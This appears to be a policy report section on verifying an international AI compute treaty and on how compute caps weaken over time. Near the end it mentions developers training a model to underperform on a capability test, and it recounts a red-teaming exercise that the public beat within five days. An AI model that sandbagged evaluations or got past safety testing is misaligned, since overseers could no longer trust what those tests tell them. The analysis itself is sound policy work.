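Once inspectors have found the chips, they still need to know how they are being used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that draws on interviews with 18 experts, divides verification into four checks: that declared work happened as declared, that it complied with the rules, that declared data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. Anyone who wants to cheat will look for the weakest check, so if inspectors catch 95% of false declarations but only 10% of hidden data centres, a cheat will build a hidden data centre.

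They propose six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four checks.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip runs only approved system software and keeps a record of its work | Limited versions exist, probably open to attack |
| Network taps | Devices on the cables between chips compare the traffic with the declared work | Needs research and new equipment |
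| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how hard the chips are working, and a separate cluster reruns samples | Needs research and new equipment |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Exists |

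Inspectors could check a developer's declarations by rerunning a sample of the declared work. While training a model, the developer regularly saves a copy of its weights. If it declares that it turned copy 40 into copy 41 with certain code and data, inspectors would load copy 40 onto a separate cluster, repeat the step and see whether they get copy 41. They could also repeat a request that a finished model answered and compare the answers, although tiny rounding differences between chips complicate the comparison. Both governments would guard the cluster, which could receive secret data but send out only a short result such as "pass" or "fail".

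Network taps could help detect training, because chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that run a model for users. The draft agreement would also let inspectors require slow cables between chips, which would hinder training but not ordinary use.

Features built into a chip could reveal the most about what the chip is computing, and companies including Nvidia and Huawei have built or announced early versions. Britain's AI Security Institute has used some of this technology in a pilot with Anthropic. But each government would have to trust chips that its rival may have designed. Taps and sensors partly avoid this problem because both sides could examine the devices before attaching them to existing chips.

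Baker and colleagues expect that evading all three technical layers will be possible until researchers make substantial progress. For the on-chip mechanisms, Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne and co-authors. It put development at two to five years for versions that could withstand a capable state that risked serious consequences if caught, though weaker versions could be ready in months. Scher and colleagues saw little progress in the following year, so they still expected development to take two to five years from late 2025, plus one or two years to refit existing chips. On those figures, reliable versions would be in place sometime between about 2028 and 2032.

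Until then, inspectors would have to stay in the data centres. If they could not tell what some chips were doing, the draft would require the owner to switch those chips off. That rule is safe but very expensive, and governments would face great pressure to accept weaker evidence.

### A forbidden run in a declared data centre

The operator of a declared data centre with 10,000 H100s, meant to serve an existing model, could secretly use 1,000 of them to train a new one. The run would pass the ceiling after 12 days. Satellites would not detect this, because the building was already hot and busy, and the chip register would still be correct.

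The operator has to account for the 1,000 chips. If it declares them idle, inspectors could detect the lie from power meter readings within hours. If it invents jobs for them, one in ten declared jobs is false. Inspectors who rerun 20 randomly chosen jobs have an 88% chance of picking at least one false job, so weekly checks would probably catch the operator before the run passed the ceiling.

A cleverer operator could declare only real jobs but claim that they needed all 10,000 chips when 9,000 were enough, and divert the other 1,000. The meter readings and reruns would then match the declaration. To detect the diversion, inspectors must know how many chips the work should have taken, and Baker and colleagues list estimating this number among the unsolved problems. If inspectors can only estimate it to within 15%, a diversion of 10% could go unnoticed indefinitely.

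The network taps would have the best chance of catching this operator. They could reveal the heavy traffic among the 1,000 chips within hours, if someone had worked out how to analyse it and did so continuously. Records stored in the chips could reveal the run when inspectors next collected those records. An employee might report the run on the first day or never. Interviews would help only at the next round, and an intelligence agency might hear of the run at any time. With today's tools, the first warning would probably come from a person, possibly after the run had finished.

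The three layers that depend on people also share a weakness, since a small, loyal team at a guarded military site could defeat all of them at once. If they were fully independent and each had an even chance of detecting the run, all three would miss it only one time in eight.

Baker and colleagues designed their scheme to catch violations involving thousands of chips over several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the draft's ceiling, so the scheme may miss smaller runs that still exceed the ceiling. Those runs matter less, because a cheat gains little from a model just above the ceiling when stronger ones are already in use. A cheat with 1,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The low ceiling therefore gives inspectors extra time to find the violations that matter most, provided that dangerous models continue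 to need far more compute than the ceiling allows.

If one government suspects another of a violation, the draft agreement gives the accused five days to explain. Inspectors can then demand entry to a site within 24 hours, but only if the United States and China both agree. Either could therefore veto an inspection on its own territory. This is a serious weakness in an agreement meant mainly to reassure those two countries about each other. It also departs from the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft is modeled.

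A government could also break the limit openly. If it expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s, it could reach 10^26 FLOP in 12 days. The draft would let other members respond with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on the data centre. Before leaving, a member must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. A government leaving to train a forbidden model would have little reason to comply.

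### Daley's three warnings

Governments may find it hard to accept even monitoring that works. Daley draws three warnings from the history of arms control and applies them to a milder agreement. Under it, the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but would accept no limit on training compute.

He first warns that giving inspectors access reveals secrets, the problem Coe and Vaynman found in weapons inspections. A data centre is easy to recognise, like a single-purpose missile silo, but it has many uses, like a fermenter that can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The same chips may run a shopping assistant and analyse military intelligence, so an inspector who measures their activity could learn how quickly a country can switch its computing to military work.

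Better monitoring can also make spying easier. Suppose a laboratory reports only its total chip use each week. If the total rises sharply every few months and then falls, a rival may be able to work out when the next model is due, especially if it combines the figures with job advertisements and satellite images. The rival can also store the data and analyse it later with better AI, so before sharing data, a government has to consider what a rival might infer from it with future systems.

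Daley argues that whether verification is "adequate" is a political judgement. Supporters of a system that detects nine violations in ten can call it a strong deterrent, while opponents can point to the one it misses. Opponents of a complete nuclear test ban emphasised that an explosion could be muffled in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but nobody knew how practical it would be for cheating. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise turn every imaginable evasion into a new technical requirement.

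The three problems reinforce one another. Fear of spying leads a government to withhold data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Its rival then demands more access, and the fear of spying grows.

Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability, which means the monitored side should be able to check exactly what information inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The guarded cluster that reports only "pass" or "fail" is a good example. The draft agreement is much weaker here because, although it has rules against copying a developer's code and data, it requires the technical body to give both governments everything it receives, unfiltered.

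He also wants independent experts to try to defeat the monitoring system under assumptions both sides have accepted beforehand. They would publish their conclusions and margins of error but not a guide to cheating. Scientists from both countries should test the equipment together before negotiations begin, as seismologists did for the test ban, but in short cycles rather than over two decades. Monitoring should continue throughout a training run, with quick inspections and penalties that increase in steps, because it is too late for a government to learn of a violation after someone has trained and copied the model.

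Daley expects these measures to slow the cycle of suspicion, not end it. The success of the missile scanner at Votkinsk supports his emphasis on filtering. But his proposal assumes that both governments want warning of each other's progress. A government that expected a short lead in AI to bring lasting dominance would have little reason to give warning of its own progress.

### The case against a binding limit

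Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the most sweeping objections in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They expect American courts and agencies to make American companies obey a treaty while China's ruling party ignores it, much as Germany evaded the Treaty of Versailles. They argue that even an agreement both sides kept would favour China, because it would slow the United States, which is ahead. They want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and rented computing for as long as possible.

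They also think AI is unsuited to arms control. The same model can draft a legal document or a fraudulent email without any visible change in the hardware, so they conclude that inspections and ceilings cannot work. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the part of the article that makes this argument.

Dodge and Hochberg's point about hardware is correct for running a finished model, and the draft agreement has a real gap there. The point is weaker against a limit on training, which occupies many chips for days or months. It also undermines their own policy, because American officials have to know where chips are and who is using them to keep chips and rented computing from China. Treaty inspectors would need much of the same information. Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that the present controls leak.

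Scher and colleagues anticipated several of these critics' points. They assume that China and the United States will distrust each other, so each would run its own verification through its intelligence agencies. They accept that the agreement would give up the American lead, delay useful AI, risk exposing secrets and give governments powers they could abuse. In their view, even a 10% chance of human extinction outweighs these costs. Someone who thinks that chance is closer to one in a thousand could agree with everything they say about verification and still oppose the agreement.

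The American think tank R Street published *AI Dialogue with China* a week before a meeting between Trump and Xi. The paper recommends talking to China without signing any agreement. It warns that Japan left the naval treaties after its rivals had spent years designing fleets around them, and that the Soviet Union secretly built biological weapons while party to a convention that banned them. R Street sees the same danger here because it knows of no measure for AI comparable to a warship's tonnage.

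Japan gave two years' notice before leaving the Washington Naval Treaty, which gave the other navies time to respond. The biological weapons ban had no inspections, so its failure is a better argument for verification than against agreements. Training compute is roughly equivalent to the tonnage that the naval treaty limited. It is easier to define than a model's abilities, but like tonnage it is an imperfect guide to strength, and governments can misreport it.

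MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, object mainly to the timing. They think the two governments lack the trust to negotiate limits and should begin with regular meetings of technical experts. The experts would compare ways of testing models for dangerous abilities and keeping them under control, and neither side would make its precautions depend on the other's. The talks would exclude export controls, access to American models and China's open models. MacCarthy and Schonander cite a 2024 meeting in Geneva, where American technical experts faced Chinese diplomats and the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

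Scher and colleagues would also start with modest steps: joint declarations, research on verification and an exchange of information. Their staged plan bans large training runs only in the later stages. The two groups disagree about how long governments can safely wait. MacCarthy and Schonander would consider red lines only after trust has grown. Scher and colleagues reply to such proposals that chips are spreading, that governments may start building secret data centres, and that once someone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors will have to control its use as well as any further training.

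The Brookings approach is much closer to what the two governments have accepted so far. It could also produce the joint testing that Daley wants, since experts can compare monitoring equipment without agreeing on a limit. But it would leave each country free to train models of any size, and a government that feared falling behind would have no more reason to hold back than it has now.

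## How a limit on training compute weakens over time

A cap on training compute restricts less each year, even if every government keeps to it. Developers find better algorithms and improve existing models, users use more compute for each answer, and engineers learn to spread training across many sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that models trained at its proposed ceiling will be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time an agreement takes effect.

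### Better algorithms

Effective compute is the amount of compute a developer would have needed, at some starting date, to train an equally capable model. If developers get r times as much from each operation every year, then:

effective compute = actual compute × r^years

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year. The 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to yearly gains of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. A cautious government might still plan for a sixfold yearly gain, just outside that range, because the estimate measured how well models predict text and left out most of the later training that teaches them to reason.

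| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a 10^25 FLOP run is worth after 2 years | After 5 years | Time until it is worth 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 7.8 years |
| 3 times | 9 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^27 | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^28 | 2.6 years |

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120B in August 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that training it took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the estimate for GPT-4, yet it is much better than GPT-4 at mathematics and programming. Some of that improvement comes from reasoning at length before answering, so better training methods don't explain all of it.

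A cap might itself slow these gains. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that many of the largest improvements help mainly at large scale, and that small models have improved much more slowly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model algorithmic progress as a result of investment in compute. They conclude that growth in the length of tasks AI can complete must be proportional to growth in compute. If that length doubles every seven months, halving the growth rate of compute would make it double every 14 months. They describe their experimental evidence as limited, and their model assumes that software alone cannot drive a rapid acceleration.

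But a cap on the size of each run does not limit a company's total compute. With 100,000 H100s, a company could test new algorithms in about 3,000 runs of 10^24 FLOP a year. Scher and colleagues therefore propose banning much of this research too, but enforcement would rely heavily on interviews and whistleblowers, because testing a useful idea may take only a few chips.

### More computing for each answer

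A cap on training compute does not limit how much compute a model uses to answer a question. Many models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and users can also ask the same question many times and take the most common answer. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that its R1-Zero model solved 71.0% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics contest. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7% with no further training.

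Repetition helps most when answers are easy to check. If a model finds a way to break into a program in 5% of its attempts, and software can test each attempt, 50 independent attempts have a 92% chance of producing at least one that works.

A model performs about two operations for every weight it uses to produce each token (a word or part of a word). A model that uses 100 billion weights and writes 100,000 tokens therefore performs about 2 × 10^16 FLOP. Sixty-four such answers take about 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a seven-thousandth of the amount at which the draft agreement would begin to monitor training. However, the user needs this computing for every question, while the developer trains the model only once. Extra computing per answer therefore weakens a cap most for a small number of valuable tasks, such as AI research or hacking.

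### Improving existing models

R1-Zero also shows how much a developer can gain from further training. DeepSeek started with the base version of V3, which solved 15.6% of the same contest problems, and trained it further by rewarding correct answers until it solved 71.0%. This took about 101,000 chip-hours, less than 4% of the 2.8 million used to train V3.

DeepSeek then used 800,000 examples, mostly answers from its reasoning model R1, to train smaller existing models. One of them, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6% of the problems. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of similarly training their models on answers from Anthropic's models.

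The draft agreement's lower ceiling for further training would limit this, but better algorithms weaken that ceiling too. Developers can also give an old model new tools, such as a search engine or a program that checks its code, without training it further.

### Training over many sites

Chips that train a model together usually need fast links between them, which is why inspectors look for large buildings. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips work separately and exchange results only occasionally. In a test with eight groups, it performed as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres. That May, the company Prime Intellect used computers around the world to further train an existing 32-billion-weight model.

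Training on scattered computers is still far behind the frontier. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the largest decentralised run as of July 2026 at about 0.1% of frontier scale. It adds that hundreds of ordinary chips are a poor substitute for one H100, because small memories and communication delays make them much less useful than their combined speed suggests.

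A training run split among sites still counts in full towards a cap on total FLOP, so splitting is a lawful way around a limit only if the limit applies to each site. Splitting does weaken monitoring of a total cap, because the draft agreement lets groups of up to 16 H100s stay outside monitored facilities. Fifty such groups working together could reach the draft's ceiling in about 15 days with perfect links, or in a month if slow links halved their speed.

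### Gan's model of a shrinking response window

The number of chips can also keep growing under an agreement. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a complete pause in which a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop improving their AI systems, but their compute doubles every six months. In this model, the later the follower secretly restarts, the more chips it has and the faster it catches up, which leaves the leader less time to respond.

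The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader:

follower's monthly progress = a + δ × G

Here a is the speed of its own research, G is the gap between the two countries' models, and δ is the share of the gap it closes each month by learning from the leader. If the leader stands still and a stays constant, the follower draws level after T months:

T = ln(1 + δG ÷ a) ÷ δ

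Gan assumes that the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped. Catching up takes more than six months because the follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. The formula gives 12 months if δ is 13.3% and learning from the leader initially contributes 3.92 times as much as the follower's own research.

In the model, quadrupling compute only doubles research speed, so a one-year pause, during which compute quadruples, doubles a. The ratio then falls from 3.92 to 1.96, and the catch-up time falls to ln(2.96) ÷ 0.133, or about 8.2 months. After a two-year pause, the catch-up time is about 5.1 months. Gan's full model, which also lets research speed up during the catch-up, gives 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

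A pause can last only if neither country expects to gain by cheating. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances secretly and its rival does not respond in time. If the rival finds out in time, both countries race. If the chance of this is p, the average payoff from cheating is 3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p, which is no higher than the 2.5 from pausing once p reaches 32%.

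Suppose monitoring would uncover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, and the response window is w months:

p = 1 − e^(−mw), so m must be at least 0.383 ÷ w

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing, so m cannot exceed 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556. Both conditions hold only while the window, w, is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.9 months. The window falls below that length at month 18.9.

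| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring rate needed (m) | Value of pausing after monitoring costs (racing = 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

In the model, cooperation holds until month 25.5 if both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, because this makes the pause safer and more valuable. It holds until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. The model stops applying after that, because a new breakout could not succeed before the 36-month pause ended.

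These dates are not forecasts of how long a real agreement would last. The values placed on survival and on strategic control determine the payoffs, and Gan says no evidence guides the choice of those values. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries cannot reach an agreement. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation ends at month 10.9. A follower with as many chips as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months from the start, so an agreement would fail at the original monitoring cost. The window shrinks during the pause in all of these cases, so that result depends much less on the assumptions than any date does.

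Another of Gan's assumptions, about monitoring, probably makes the agreement look stronger than it would be. At the minimum level of monitoring, a secret advance would still succeed 68% of the time. Reducing this to 10% would require a monitoring rate of 0.19 at the start, more than three times what either country would pay for. The assumption that being overtaken during the pause is decisive probably makes the agreement look weaker than it would be. With Gan's numbers, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

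### Plan A, a pause in stages

Gan applies the model to Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan's six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen. The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

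| Stage | What the two countries do |
|---|---|
| From 2029 | Agree not to race, trace existing chips, control the supply of new ones, and move them to data centres that both countries can audit |
| Early 2030s | Let companies train stronger models under a shared ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate |
| 2035 | Pause at about the level of the best human experts, and use those models to study how to make stronger ones safe |
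| 2040 | Resume development |

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, gives three reasons why the pause cannot last indefinitely: the agreement may collapse, someone may be using hidden chips, and better chips and algorithms will eventually let small groups train dangerous models. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips, and calculates that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the 1.5% they miss.

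That is far longer than Gan's window of a few months, mainly because Gan's follower restarts its whole research programme. By Gan's rule for research speed, a hidden project with 1.5% of the follower's chips would work at about 12% of the follower's speed. The simple formula then gives a catch-up time of 26 months instead of 12, provided the hidden project still learns from the leader as quickly. By then the project would only have matched the paused models, whereas the AI Futures Project's estimate is for reaching a decisive advantage.

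A country that openly left the agreement could use all its chips. For this reason, *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, ranks the collapse of the deal as a larger risk than a secret project. It recommends preparing measures in advance, called "mutually assured compute destruction", that would make chips easier to control after a collapse.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the pause would also store up banned algorithms. Companies could research new methods but would have to publish them, and governments would decide which were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could adopt all the banned methods at once, and Forethought thinks that country might have superintelligence within a week. More companies and countries would become able to do this during the 2030s. The one-week figure depends on how much AI can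 speed up AI research, which nobody has measured at that level. But the basic problem is similar to the one in Gan's model and probably worse, because Gan's model does not include a store of unused algorithms.

Plan A would slow the growth of compute. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise an interview in which Kokotajlo described a cap-and-trade system. Companies would buy and sell permits for new chips, and total compute could at most double each year. Kokotajlo put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%. *Additional research for Plan A* suggests studying a version that limits compute more and algorithms less. The team expects this version to be easier to enforce and remains very uncertain about secret projects.

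### Deciding when a limit should loosen

Finke finds that treaties contain little about when they have succeeded, so he or she proposes four criteria for a condition for relaxing restrictions. The condition should accurately reflect the remaining danger, be easy to verify, leave governments enough freedom to decide, and have worked in earlier treaties. Finke ranks accuracy first, then freedom to decide, ease of verification and precedent, assuming that the parties fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

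| Condition for loosening the limit | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Freedom of decision | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period ends | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A party cites extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Countries create a joint AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and preparedness improve enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

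The most accurate condition is difficult to write. In an experiment Finke describes, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have loosened the limit too early. If the condition is instead an absence of incidents, anyone who wants to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose.

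Finke therefore recommends keeping the limit in force for a fixed five years. During this time, a new organisation would propose conditions covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would have to approve these conditions. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it.

Five years gives the organisation time to study the dangers, but the cap would be much weaker by then. If efficiency tripled every year, a training run at the cap would achieve as much after five years as a run with 243 times the compute would have at the start. A party that wanted the limit to end could also exploit the deadline by rejecting every proposed condition and then refusing an extension. Keeping the limit in force until the parties approved new conditions would prevent this, although some governments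 might then refuse to sign.

### Four months' notice against a shrinking window

Finke would let a party withdraw because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months and the Paris climate agreement a year. Four months is shorter than most notice periods in a set of 86 agreements that Finke cites. Finke chose this period so that members could respond if a country outside the agreement was building a large data centre.

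A member that cheats may already have its data centre. If its rival must give four months' notice before restarting, the rival will take four months longer to respond. In Gan's example, cooperation then requires a catch-up time of at least 10.9 months (6.9 + 4). The catch-up time falls below that about four months into the pause, so cooperation would end then instead of at month 18.9.

The delay matters even if the parties ignore monitoring costs. At month 18, the follower needs 7.1 months to catch up. If the leader takes three months to discover the breach and then waits out a four-month notice period, it can restart about three days before the follower catches up. By month 24, the leader would have to discover the breach within about seven weeks to restart in time.

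A notice period is more useful when a party leaves honestly, because its rivals can prepare to restart at the same time. An agreement could keep four months' notice for ordinary withdrawal and let a party suspend its duties immediately after a proven breach. Someone would still have to decide what counts as proof, and a government that wanted to leave quickly would have a reason to accuse a rival of a breach.

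### Ways to keep a limit effective

Negotiators could lower the cap on a schedule. If efficiency triples each year, cutting the cap by two-thirds each year keeps its effect roughly constant. But an error in the estimated rate compounds. If efficiency actually rises sixfold a year, after five years the cap allows 32 times as much effective compute as the parties intended. If it rises only 1.8 times a year, the cap allows about one-thirteenth as much as they intended. Regular reviews could correct the schedule, as with the Montreal Protocol's adjustments, though a country that benefits from a loose cap may resist lowering it.

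A falling cap also becomes harder to check. A cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP and falls to a third of its value each year reaches 10^22 FLOP after just over four years. Sixteen H100s, the most the draft agreement leaves unmonitored, can complete a run of that size in about a week.

A limit on the total stock of chips restricts more of the ways around a training cap, because it also limits experiments and the computing spent on each answer. It would also slow the shrinking of the response window Gan describes. If compute doubled every year, as Plan A would allow, instead of every six months, the window would shrink about half as fast. If the stock stopped growing, chip growth would no longer shorten the window, though better algorithms still could.

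Freezing the number of chips would be expensive because the same chips run medical software, search engines and other harmless services. It would also keep hidden chips from shrinking as a share of the total. If 1.5% of today's stock is hidden and the declared stock doubles five times, the hidden share falls to about 0.05%. Faster growth therefore reduces the danger from a hidden project but increases the danger from an open breakout, which is probably more urgent if the agreement is fragile.

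Plan A's ceiling applies directly to the capabilities governments fear, so more efficient algorithms would not automatically weaken it. But developers could evade it, for example by training a model to do badly on the test. A model that passed without such training could also exceed the ceiling later, if its owner gave it better tools or let it work longer on each problem. Officials would therefore have to repeat the tests with ample compute. They can also test a model only after it has been trained, whereas a compute cap lets them intervene earlier.
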